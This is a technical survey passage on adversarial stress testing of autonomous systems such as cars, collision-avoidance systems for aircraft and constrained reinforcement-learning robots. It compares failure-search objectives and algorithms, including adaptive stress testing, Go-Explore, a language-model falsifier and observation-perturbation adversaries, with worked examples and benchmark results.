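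DYNASTO first trains this adversary with reinforcement learning. It then replays the adversary's recorded actions from different starting positions, lanes, speeds and headings, while the tested car reacts afresh. With the same total of 4,000 tests, this method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. It found about 200 distinct failures for each of two tested cars, which a clustering program grouped into about 12 patterns. In some, the tested car changed lanes into a vehicle beside it, and in others it failed to brake when the car in front slowed down.

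The objective mattered as much as the algorithm. An older reinforcement-learning adversary that received the same reward for every collision found fewer valid failures than a simple search over fixed sequences of actions. With the reward for valid failures, reinforcement learning beat that search.

Whether a collision counts as valid still depends on the assumed reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance at 25 m/s would be 30 m instead of 10 m, so DYNASTO can count a crash as the automated car's fault even when few human drivers would have avoided it. The rules also cover the whole run up to the collision, so one unsafe cut-in near the start can disqualify a later collision that was the tested car's fault. The experiments used only two vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator.

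### Any failure, the likeliest failure or the failure rate

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks for an adversary. In the table, $S(x)$ is the safety score of the rollout that disturbances $x$ produce, and $p(x)$ is the probability of those disturbances under the tester's model.

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Falsification | find any $x$ in $X$ with $S(x) < 0$ |
| Likeliest failure | $\max_x\ p(x)$ subject to $S(x) < 0$ |
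| Failure probability | $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}[S(x)<0]\big]$ |

Falsification works without a probability model and suits an engineer looking for bugs. Finding the most likely failure is more useful when some failure is always possible. Estimating the failure probability usually requires special sampling methods, because a mature system rarely fails.

Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the probability of each other failure. But it doesn't bound their combined probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of 0.001 and 1,000 others have a probability of 0.00005 each, the total is about 0.05. Fixing only the most likely failure would hardly change the failure rate.

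### Adding likelihood to the score

For falsification, the adversary can simply minimise $S(x)$. To make it prefer likely failures, Corso and colleagues give two options. One subtracts a likelihood term from the score, with a weight $\lambda > 0$ that the tester chooses:

$$\min_x\ S(x) - \lambda\,p(x).$$

The other is a two-part objective, which switches from safety to likelihood once the adversary has found a failure:

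$$\min_x\ \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } S(x) \ge 0\\ -p(x) & \text{if } S(x) < 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the adversary must choose one of three disturbances: a likely one that causes no failure, a fairly unlikely one that causes a mild failure, and a very unlikely one that causes a severe failure.

| Disturbance | $S$ | $p$ | $S - p$ | $S - 10p$ | Two-part objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **−2.6** | 0.4 |
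| Mild failure | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.7 | **−0.05** |
| Severe failure | −2 | 0.001 | **−2.001** | −2.01 | −0.001 |

The mild failure is the most likely failure, and the adversary picks it only under the two-part objective. With a weight of 1, the adversary picks the severe failure. With a weight of 10, it picks a disturbance that causes no failure. No weight makes it pick the mild failure, because the mild failure scores higher than the safe disturbance only below a weight of 2.4 and higher than the severe failure only above about 37.

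Corso and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the weighted version may be easier to optimise. The two-part objective can be difficult to optimise when a long run of disturbances has a tiny probability. If $p(x)$ is around $10^{-18}$, as it was for some of the aircraft failures below, every failure scores almost zero and the adversary can hardly distinguish them. Taking logarithms solves this problem.

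### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) is the reinforcement-learning method behind the ACAS X tests, and its aim is to find the likeliest failure. At each step, the adversary observes the state $s_t$ of the simulator, chooses a disturbance $x_t$ and receives a reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

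where $R_E$ is a bonus of zero or more and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among failing runs the adversary earns most from the likeliest. This holds only without discounting.

The next table compares three short runs. The bonus for a failure is zero, and a safe run receives a penalty of 10,000, a value Koren and colleagues use in one of their examples.

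| Outcome | Disturbance probabilities | Sum of logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | −3.69 | 0 | −3.69 |
| Failure | 0.9, 0.01, 0.9 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| Safe | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | −10,000 | −10,000.32 |

The run with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 scores highest. Its overall probability is 0.025, about three times that of the other failure, which is less likely because it includes one rare event, even though its other two events are very ordinary. The safe run is the most likely of all, but the penalty puts its score far below the others. With a penalty of only 4, the safe run would total −4.32, and the adversary would prefer it to the less likely failure.

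The penalty needed depends on how improbable the failures are. In the truck study, the log-probabilities for a single run added up to negative values in the thousands. In a small trial, Warner and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with a collision from 72% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,124 to −5,360. A penalty of 5,000 produced collisions in only 55% of runs, so the collision rate did not rise steadily with the penalty.

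#### The distance hint

The distance hint reduces the final penalty for a near miss, which guides an adversary that has not yet caused a failure. Koren and colleagues write the final reward of a safe run as $-\alpha - \beta f(s)$, where $\alpha$ is the large constant and $f(s)$ is, for example, the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the run ends. Early in training, the adversary learns from this to move the pedestrian towards the car.

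The distance at the end of a run can be misleading, though, because a pedestrian who passes within 0.2 m of the car and keeps walking may finish further away than one who never came close. Warner and colleagues instead use the smallest distance over the whole run, and Lee and colleagues use the closest approach of the two aircraft. Once a run fails, distance no longer counts, so AST optimizes only likelihood and doesn't distinguish a light touch from a violent crash.

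#### The sign of the likelihood term

Some papers print the likelihood term with the wrong sign. Koren and colleagues give the adversary a reward of $-g(a)$ for disturbance $a$ and recommend a $g$ proportional to $\log P(a)$. Maximising that reward would favour unlikely disturbances. In the table above, the less likely failure would score +4.82 and the other +3.69. The survey by Corso and colleagues has the same problem, because it puts $+\log p$ in a cost that the adversary minimises.

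Both papers describe their goal as finding likely failures, so these are notation errors. The minus sign is correct for another $g$ that Koren and colleagues use, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its average, because that $g$ grows as disturbances become less likely. The correct form is $+\log p$ in a reward and $-\log p$ in a cost.

When a disturbance can take any value, such as a sensor error in metres, $p$ is a probability density, and its size depends on the units. Measuring the error in centimetres divides the density by 100, which subtracts about 4.6 from the total at every step. A long failure loses more than a short one, so changing the units alone can change which ranks higher. Failures of the same length keep their order.

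#### Does it find the likeliest failure?

AST can find failures that random sampling misses. When Warner and colleagues drew sensor errors at random, the commercial truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of its runs. A trained AST adversary made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs.

But AST's failures were far from the most likely ones, with log-probabilities averaging about −2,870. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, produced only the nine collisions discussed above, but their log-probabilities averaged about −1,491. The difference is a factor of roughly $10^{599}$ in probability density. AST also settled on similar failures, and it often pushed the perceived position to the right before the leftward shift that caused the crash, which made the run less likely for no benefit. The reward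 correctly defines the most likely failure, but the learning algorithm may find only much less likely ones.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude. They used a statistical model based on radar data to generate realistic encounters between two aircraft. Each search kept the starting positions fixed and varied how the pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow. Pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The simulated sensors had no noise, so faulty readings could not have caused any of the failures.

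The adversary simulated each two-aircraft encounter 2,000 times and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the adversary found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

The adversary chose how the pilots flew, so these figures are not accident rates. In nearly six million ordinary simulations of encounters from the same model, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in only about one of every 5,700. A failed search also doesn't show that an encounter is safe, since the adversary may have missed a failure.

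In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in height during the five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flew against the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered this last kind even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an earlier warning of nearby traffic and the simulator left out its effect. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the search can misjudge which failures are most likely.

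Making ACAS X intervene earlier would prevent some of these cases but would also cause more unnecessary alerts. A failure involving three aircraft pointed to a clearer fault. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told all of them to climb at the same rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

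#### Comparing two systems

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, didn't. The adversary ran both systems in parallel with the same seeds. It earned a bonus if ACAS X failed and lost the same amount if TCAS failed. It was also rewarded for smaller miss distances under ACAS X and larger ones under TCAS.

Across 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 near collisions that only ACAS X suffered, from 10 of the encounters. With the roles reversed, it found 39 that only TCAS suffered, from 22 encounters. This agrees with larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The comparison also showed that the new design, ACAS X, tends to alert later, which avoids needless alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

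### Task reward is a different target

An adversary that tries to minimise the tested agent's task reward can be led away from safety failures. Suppose a delivery robot normally earns a task reward of 8 and has a safety score of 0.3. If a false sensor reading shows an obstacle across its path, the robot stops, earns 0 and has a safety score of 1.5. If a false reading instead hides a real obstacle, the robot takes a short cut past it, earns 10 and has a safety score of −0.4. An adversary minimising task reward would choose the first reading, although only the second lowers the safety score.

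An adversary that minimises task reward will choose the imaginary obstacle and report a robot standing still. One that minimises the safety score will hide the real obstacle and report a dangerous pass, even though the robot earned more task reward than usual. The two objectives lead to the same choice more often when an accident ends the run, because the agent then loses the rest of its reward.

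They are especially likely to conflict for an agent trained with a cost budget. Such an agent has learned to give up some reward to stay safe, so a disturbance that makes it less careful may raise its reward. A tester who watches only for falling rewards would miss that failure.

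## Choose and run the search

After setting the adversary's limits and objective, the tester needs an algorithm to pick the disturbances. The choice of algorithm can make a large difference. On the speed-limit benchmark from the first section, a language model caused a failure with its first proposal, while random sampling found none in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

### One loop for every method

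Nearly all the methods fit this loop:

```
history = empty list
repeat until the simulation budget runs out:
    x       = propose(history)           # choose disturbances
    rollout = simulate(tested_agent, x)
    score   = S(rollout)
    if score < 0:
        return x, rollout                # a failure
    add (x, rollout, score) to history   # update
```

The methods differ mainly in how they propose disturbances. Some choose a complete set before the simulation starts, while others choose one step at a time as it runs. A tester who wants the most likely failure keeps searching after finding the first one.

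In the speed-limit benchmark, the adversary sets ten throttle and brake values to push a car above 120 within 20 seconds. Suppose it starts with the near miss described earlier, which has full throttle at only the first three points and scores about +0.4. The throttle points are 8.3 seconds apart and the simulator interpolates between them, so the throttle starts to close after 16.7 seconds. The loop stores this result and continues.

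Raising the fourth throttle value to 100 keeps the throttle fully open until 25 seconds. This covers the whole 20-second window, so the score is about −0.2 and the loop stops. Only one of the ten numbers had to change, but an algorithm given only the numbers and scores has to find which one.

### Searching with the final score

Random sampling ignores the history. If a failure requires six specific numbers out of the ten to fall in the best tenth of their range, a random proposal succeeds about once in a million tries. Random sampling is still worth running first, because it needs only a pass-or-fail verdict and some elaborate methods do worse, as the tests of nearly flawless agents below show.

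Simulated annealing makes random changes to its current disturbances $x$. It always accepts a change that lowers the score, and it accepts a worse proposal $x'$ with probability

$$e^{-\beta\,(S(x')-S(x))}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the search accepts a change that worsens the score from 0.4 to 1.4 about 14% of the time. This helps it escape from points where every small change makes the score worse.

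Evolutionary search keeps a population of disturbances, combines the lowest-scoring ones and mutates the results. A single mutation could turn the near miss above into a failure. Corso and colleagues say that evolutionary methods can work well with very large input spaces but are not guaranteed to find the best answer. Both methods stall when the score is flat, as CMA-ES did on the gear requirement described earlier.

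Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take a lot of compute. It fits a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the scores of untested disturbances and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search next tests a disturbance whose score is likely to be low or whose prediction is very uncertain. The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many variables or many past tests.

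A search that relies too heavily on its surrogate can also keep returning to the same region. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) guard against this by drawing some tests at random. Their surrogate was a neural network, first trained on a different version of the agent, that predicted failures in a pursuit game where each test consists of 60 numbers. The network's average precision, which measures how well it ranks failures above safe tests, ended at 0.156 when a fifth of the tests were drawn at random and at 0.127 when none were.

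### Searching step by step

Tree search builds up a rollout in pieces. In the car example, it could keep the first 17 seconds of the near miss and try different throttle settings from there. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version, chooses the disturbance $x$ in state $s$ that maximises

$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average return so far (high when the safety score is low), $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has visited a state 100 times. A setting tried 90 times with an average return of 0.5 gets a value of 0.73. A setting tried 10 times with an average of 0.2 gets 0.88, so the search tries that one next.

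Tree search requires a simulator that can return to an earlier point in a run, usually by replaying the same disturbances. The method works poorly on long runs because the tree becomes too large.

A reinforcement-learning adversary instead learns a policy for choosing disturbances. It handles long runs and random environments, and it only requires a simulator that can restart and step forward. But it often needs many simulations, and its training can be unstable.

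An early example used the same simulated car. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the adversary a reward at each step of

$$r_t = e^{-\rho_t} - 1,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the robustness margin at that step. A margin of 3 earns about −0.95, a margin of 0 earns 0, and a violation by 1 earns about 1.72. The total therefore depends mostly on the worst steps. But margins of 20 and 50 both earn almost exactly −1, so the adversary gets little guidance far from the limit unless the tester rescales the margin.

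Akazaki and colleagues tried 20 times to break each of nine requirements, running up to 200 simulations per attempt. One requirement was that the car never exceed a speed limit. An adversary trained with a double deep Q-network, which picks the action its critic rates highest, made the car exceed the limit in every attempt, after a median of 63 simulations. Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples near the best inputs so far, never did.

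On two requirements about gears, the same adversary succeeded in only 5% and 10% of attempts, while the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85%. The adversary tended to choose extreme throttle and brake values, which don't break the gear requirements.

### A language model as the adversary

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to propose each new test. The prompt gives the requirement as a formula and the name, range and timing of every input. It also lists the ten most recent tests in order, each with its score, the car's speed at several moments, and the critical time that determined the score. For the near miss above, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The list is empty for the first proposal.

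The input names are enough to solve the speed-limit benchmark. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote in its reasoning that the car had to exceed 120 and so needed high throttle and low brakes. On its first attempt, it proposed full throttle throughout.

To see which information helped, the researchers added it in stages, using the small model GPT-5-nano. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful runs, and shows the number of successful runs in brackets where fewer than ten out of ten succeeded. The second requirement limits the car's speed to 35 for the first 4 seconds of any simulation in which the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. The third concerns the gaps between five cars in a line, with the adversary driving the first car.

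| Information in the prompt | Speed limit | Speed at low rpm | Gaps between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and scores | 25.2 (9) | 42.6 (7) | 12.0 |
| Plus names and the requirement | 1.4 | 33.9 (9) | 59.0 (5) |
| Plus outputs over time | 1.4 | 15.3 | 49.5 (4) |
| Plus the critical time | 1.2 | 9.7 | 29.0 (7) |

For the speed limit, almost all of the benefit came from the names. For the low-rpm requirement, the model also needed feedback from earlier tests, because the adversary has to gain speed quickly without revving the engine. In the third case, the extra information made the results worse, and the model did best with numbers alone.

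#### Results against the competition

The main experiment used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, on 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement. Competition entrants may use 1,500 simulations per run, but LLM-Falsifier stopped at 100 to save money. "None" means no run found a failure, and the brackets mean the same as before.

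| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | Best 2025 tool | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed at most 120 for 20 s | 1.0 | 4.8 | none |
| Car: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 1.0 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Car: hold first gear for 2.5 s | none | 8.7 | 923.0 (1) |
| Car: hold second gear for 2.5 s | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Car: hold third gear for 2.5 s | 2.3 | 1.1 | 18.6 |
| Car: hold fourth gear for 2.5 s | none | 2.4 | 932.0 (3) |
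| Car: speed at low rpm (four versions) | 3.1–4.8 | 5.9–7.4 | 58.8–251.3 |
| Line of cars 1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Line of cars 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| Line of cars 3 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 77.9 |
| Line of cars 4 | 58.6 (5) | 176.7 | none |
| Line of cars 5 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| Line of cars, combined | 9.0 | 110.5 | 338.1 (7) |
| Magnet position 1 | 97.0 (1) | 2.0 | 38.6 |
| Magnet position 2 | none | 30.9 | none |
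| Magnet position, combined | 1.0 | 192.3 | none |
| F-16 must not hit the ground | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Steam condenser pressure | none | 45.1 | none |

LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties, when tools were ranked by most successful runs and then by fewest simulations. On six requirements, its first proposal caused a failure in every run. On four others, it never found a failure. The best competition tool for each requirement found a failure in all ten runs, and that tool was FReaK for 20 of the 21. FReaK starts from one random simulation, fits a simple model of the system, and calculates which input should give the lowest score. A tester who cares more about not missing a failure than about saving a few simulations would have reason to prefer FReaK.

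On the combined magnet requirement, GPT-5-nano succeeded with its first proposal in all ten runs even when the prompt contained only numbered inputs, so names don't explain every win. The model may have proposed a simple pattern, such as the same value throughout, which random sampling almost never produces.

Two of the complete failures involve gears, where the score is flat over large regions and the obvious extreme inputs don't work. ATheNA, another competition tool, combines the robustness score with hints that its developers write after studying each system. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report that the hint for the speed limit is high throttle and little braking, which the language model works out from the names. The hint for first gear is throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50% with heavy braking, which would be hard to guess. For the first-gear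 and fourth-gear requirements, ATheNA's developers gave the robustness score a weight of zero and used only their hints.

The language model's training data may also have included these benchmarks, since the car model derives from a published MathWorks example and the competition's models are public. Removing the names from the prompt can't show whether this helped, because it removes both the meaning of the inputs and any clue to which benchmark they come from. A fair test would use an unpublished system with informative names, which the study didn't include. Prior exposure hardly matters for the speed limit, because anyone who drives would think to try full throttle.

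Each proposal is also slow. On the car benchmarks, GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per iteration. For the speed limit, LLM-Falsifier needs 3.8 fewer simulations than FReaK. Ignoring FReaK's own computing time, it therefore saves time only if a simulation takes more than about 20 seconds.

The 2026 competition doesn't show which of the two is better, since neither entered. One of the two new entrants was CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning adversary that earns a reward at each step for how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. This gives it more guidance than a single score at the end.

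### When the score gives no guidance until failure

When the tester has only a pass-or-fail verdict, or no sensible measure of how close a run came to failing, an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances does worse than one with no reward at all. It learns to behave normally, but a mature system fails only under unusual conditions.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied this problem by comparing deep reinforcement learning, tree search and Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on a video game with very rare rewards. The comparison used a pedestrian-crossing test like the one described earlier, in which the adversary set six numbers at each step.

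Go-Explore stores points that it has reached in earlier runs and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored point, favouring promising ones and those it has rarely visited.
2. Replay the disturbances that led there.
3. Continue from there with random disturbances.
4. Store any new points, and replace an old one if the new route to it is shorter or scores better.

This lets the search go deeper into a run without rediscovering the beginning each time. To avoid looking inside the simulator, Koren and Kochenderfer identified each point only by its step number and its latest disturbance, roughly rounded. Two very different situations can therefore count as the same point, but this crude method was enough here.

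With a reward for ending close to the pedestrian, reinforcement learning, tree search and Go-Explore all found collisions, and reinforcement learning found the most likely ones. Without that reward, and with the pedestrian starting further away, reinforcement learning found none in 100 iterations. Tree search still found collisions in runs of 50 steps. When the researchers halved the time step, which doubled the run to 100 steps, only Go-Explore found a collision.

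The first collisions Go-Explore found were far from the most likely ones, so the researchers improved them with the *backward algorithm*. It starts training an adversary near the end of a known failure, where the adversary has little chance to go wrong, then moves the starting point back in stages until the adversary can produce the whole failure. The adversary can depart from the original failure, so it can find a more likely version. The backward algorithm improved the results of every method that had found a collision.

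#### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

The known failure can come from a different simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first searched a simplified simulator that takes less compute, then used the backward algorithm to adapt the failures they found to a more detailed simulator. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a collision.

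| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Detailed steps | Detailed steps in a direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy sensor readings | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The method used between 5% and 34% as many steps in the detailed simulator as the direct search did. The total number of steps rose in the second and third cases, so the method is worthwhile only if the less detailed simulator needs much less compute per step. On DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours.

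In the first three cases, the adversary also started with the policy it had learned in the low-compute simulator. This was faster than starting afresh, but the researchers saw other cases in which only a fresh start found a failure.

Some failures in a simplified simulator are artefacts of the simplification, so the method drops a candidate if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without producing a failure. It can miss failures that have no counterpart in the simplified simulator, such as those caused by a perception system that the simulator leaves out.

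### Agents that almost never fail

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The adversary could choose only the starting conditions, such as the speed and tilt of a cart balancing a pole. The researchers first checked that a better agent could pass the hardest tests in the allowed range, so the failures they found were due to flaws in the agent.

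Their method spreads tests evenly without using a score. It places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones and starts with the conditions a person would expect to be hardest. For the cart, those are the largest permitted speeds and tilts. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repeats, alongside the best result from three methods guided by the agent's task reward.

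| Task | Failure-based testing | Random testing | Best reward-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 1,617 |
| Land a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Keep a humanoid walking | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

Reward was useless in the pole task because every successful run earned exactly 500. It was misleading in the landing task because some safe starting conditions in the middle of the range also earned low rewards. In the valley task, low rewards surrounded the failures and guided the search well. The researchers also guessed wrong about which starting position was hardest in that task, which slowed their own method.

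But MDPFuzz, the reward-guided winner in the valley task, first needed 2,000 successful random tests, which the figure of 96 does not include. At that agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would find about one failure on average, so much of the advantage disappears. On the humanoid, where each test has 47 numbers, failure-based testing was not significantly better than two of the reward-guided methods.

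These results are stronger evidence against task reward than against scores in general, because none of the rival methods used a worst-margin safety score. For the cart, such a score would measure how close the pole came to its 12-degree limit, so it would distinguish a steady run from a near fall even though both earn a task reward of 500.

### Matching the method to the test

The table assumes that the tester cannot see inside the agent. With access to the agent's critic, an adversary can also follow its gradients.

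| Method | Simulation cost | Number of variables | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | cheap | any, if failures are fairly common | pass or fail |
| Failure-based testing | cheap or moderate | few, with a good guess about what is hard | pass or fail |
| Bayesian optimisation | expensive | few, or more with a neural-network surrogate | final score |
| Annealing or evolutionary search | cheap or moderate | many | final score |
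| Language model | expensive | few, with meaningful names | final score, names and ideally outputs over time |
| Tree search | cheap or moderate | short runs | control of each step and exact replay |
| Reinforcement learning | cheap | many, including long runs | control of each step and a score that gives guidance |
| Go-Explore | cheap | long runs without guidance | control of each step and exact replay |
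| Backward algorithm | expensive, with a cheap substitute | as for reinforcement learning | a known failure and the ability to start partway through it |

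## Test constrained agents with false observations

An agent trained under a limit on safety violations may be safe only while its sensors are accurate. A tester can check this by having an adversary add small errors to the agent's observations so that it chooses different actions. The tester can also compare objectives for the adversary by changing its goal while keeping the agent, the task and the permitted error the same. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on simulated robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. An adversary that tried to raise the agent's task reward often caused at least as many safety violations as one that tried to cause violations.

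### Different goals for the same error

In state $s$, the agent sees a false observation $\nu(s)$, where the rule $\nu$ is the adversary. Each number in the observation may be wrong by at most $\epsilon$. The error affects the robot's true position and speed only through the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues define two adversaries:

$$\text{maximum cost:}\ \max_{\nu} J_c(\pi\circ\nu), \qquad \text{maximum reward:}\ \max_{\nu} J_r(\pi\circ\nu).$$

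Here $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy $\pi$ acting on false observations, and $J_c$ and $J_r$ are its average total cost and reward. The maximum-cost adversary targets the safety score, since adding cost lowers it.

They compared these with random errors and with an *action-difference* adversary from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). This adversary picks the error that changes the agent's action probabilities the most. It doesn't account for what the new actions lead to, so it may only make a fast car brake.

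### Why raising reward can make an agent unsafe

In the Lagrangian example, the best permitted mixture of the fast and slow policies earns 7 and uses the whole budget of 1. Any mixture that earns more uses the fast policy more often and exceeds the budget.

Liu and colleagues prove this in general. Any policy that earns more reward than the best permitted policy must exceed the budget, because otherwise it would itself be the best permitted policy. The best permitted policy's average cost also equals the budget. If it were lower, the agent could earn more by following a higher-reward, over-budget policy in a small share of runs, while keeping its average cost within the budget. So an adversary that raises the best permitted policy's reward at all also pushes its cost over the budget.

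The argument requires that some policy earn more reward than the best permitted one, and that the error limit be large enough for the adversary to raise the reward. The result about using the whole budget also requires that the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of each run. Both results are about averages, so a single run may still be within budget.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tested agent is the best permitted policy. An agent that falls short of the best can earn more reward without exceeding the cost limit. The agents in the experiments had a cost limit of 5, and on four of the six tasks their average cost without errors was below 1.5. Still, the argument explains why reward is a useful guide for an adversary. A car driving just under the speed limit has a cost of zero, but going slightly faster earns more reward and breaks the speed limit at every step.

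### How much cost an error can add

The damage depends on how sharply the agent's behaviour changes with its observations. Liu and colleagues measure this with a number $L$: an observation error of size $\epsilon$ changes the probability of any set of actions by at most $L\epsilon$. If the agent gets one false observation, in state $s$, the added cost is at most

$$2L\epsilon\,C_{\max}\Big(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

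where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $p_s$ is the highest probability with which any action leads straight from $s$ to an unsafe state. The second term covers all later steps and allows for the worst case, in which every one of them is unsafe.

With a maximum cost of 1, the experiments' discount factor of 0.995 and $L\epsilon = 0.01$, one false observation adds at most about 4 to the expected discounted cost. Halving $L$ halves this bound, which is a reason to prefer agents whose actions change smoothly. Liu and colleagues also cite $p_s$ as a reason to stay well away from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula barely supports it, because $p_s$ is at most 1 and the other term is 199.

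Their bound for false observations at every step is much looser. With the same numbers, it allows a discounted cost more than 7,000 above the budget, although the total can't exceed 200. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the one-step bound to teams. The extended bound grows with the square of the number of agents that receive false observations, but only in proportion to the size of the error.

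### Results on six tasks

Liu and colleagues trained a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" robot with a Lagrangian version of PPO. In the Run tasks, a robot is rewarded for moving fast along a corridor, and leaving the corridor or speeding counts as unsafe. In the Circle tasks, it is rewarded for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The error limit was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, over 50 runs for each of five trained agents.

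| Task | No error | Random | Action difference | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so both new adversaries made the car unsafe about 92% of the time. The car's reward rose from 561 to 625, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought it was doing better than usual. The action-difference adversary lowered the reward to 501 and made the car slightly safer than it was without observation errors.

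*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with a separately trained Car-Run agent. The maximum-cost adversary raised the agent's cost from 0 to 282, while random errors raised it to 54.5 and the action-difference adversary to 0.2.

Liu and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimises the reward, the usual aim in research on robust agents. On Ant-Run, this cut the reward from 678 to 498 and the cost from 1.2 to 0.03. A tester who used only this adversary would have concluded that false observations make the robot safer. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that the disturbance that is worst for reward need not be worst for a safety constraint.

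The maximum-reward adversary sometimes lowered the reward, from 447 to 296 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on Drone-Circle. The theory applies only when the reward goes up, so it can't explain the extra violations on those two tasks.

Drone-Circle is also the task where the simple action-difference adversary did best, although costs there varied widely between runs. Which of the two new adversaries does better also depends on the training algorithm. Against agents trained with SAC-Lagrangian, another constrained method, maximum cost beat maximum reward in all eight comparisons, such as 112.5 to 43.5 on Car-Circle. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on teams of six agents, maximum cost did better in 10 of 12 conditions on a task with robot hands, while maximum reward did better on a running robot.

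### Why a search for cost can lose on cost

By definition, no adversary with the same error limit can cause a higher average cost than the exact maximum-cost adversary. But finding it requires planning over a whole run, so Liu and colleagues use a quicker search that treats each state separately:

$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

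The search looks for a false observation $\tilde{s}$ that leads the agent to take actions to which the cost critic $Q_c$ assigns a high cost in the true state $s$. This critic predicts the future cost of the undisturbed agent, so the search assumes that every later observation will be accurate.

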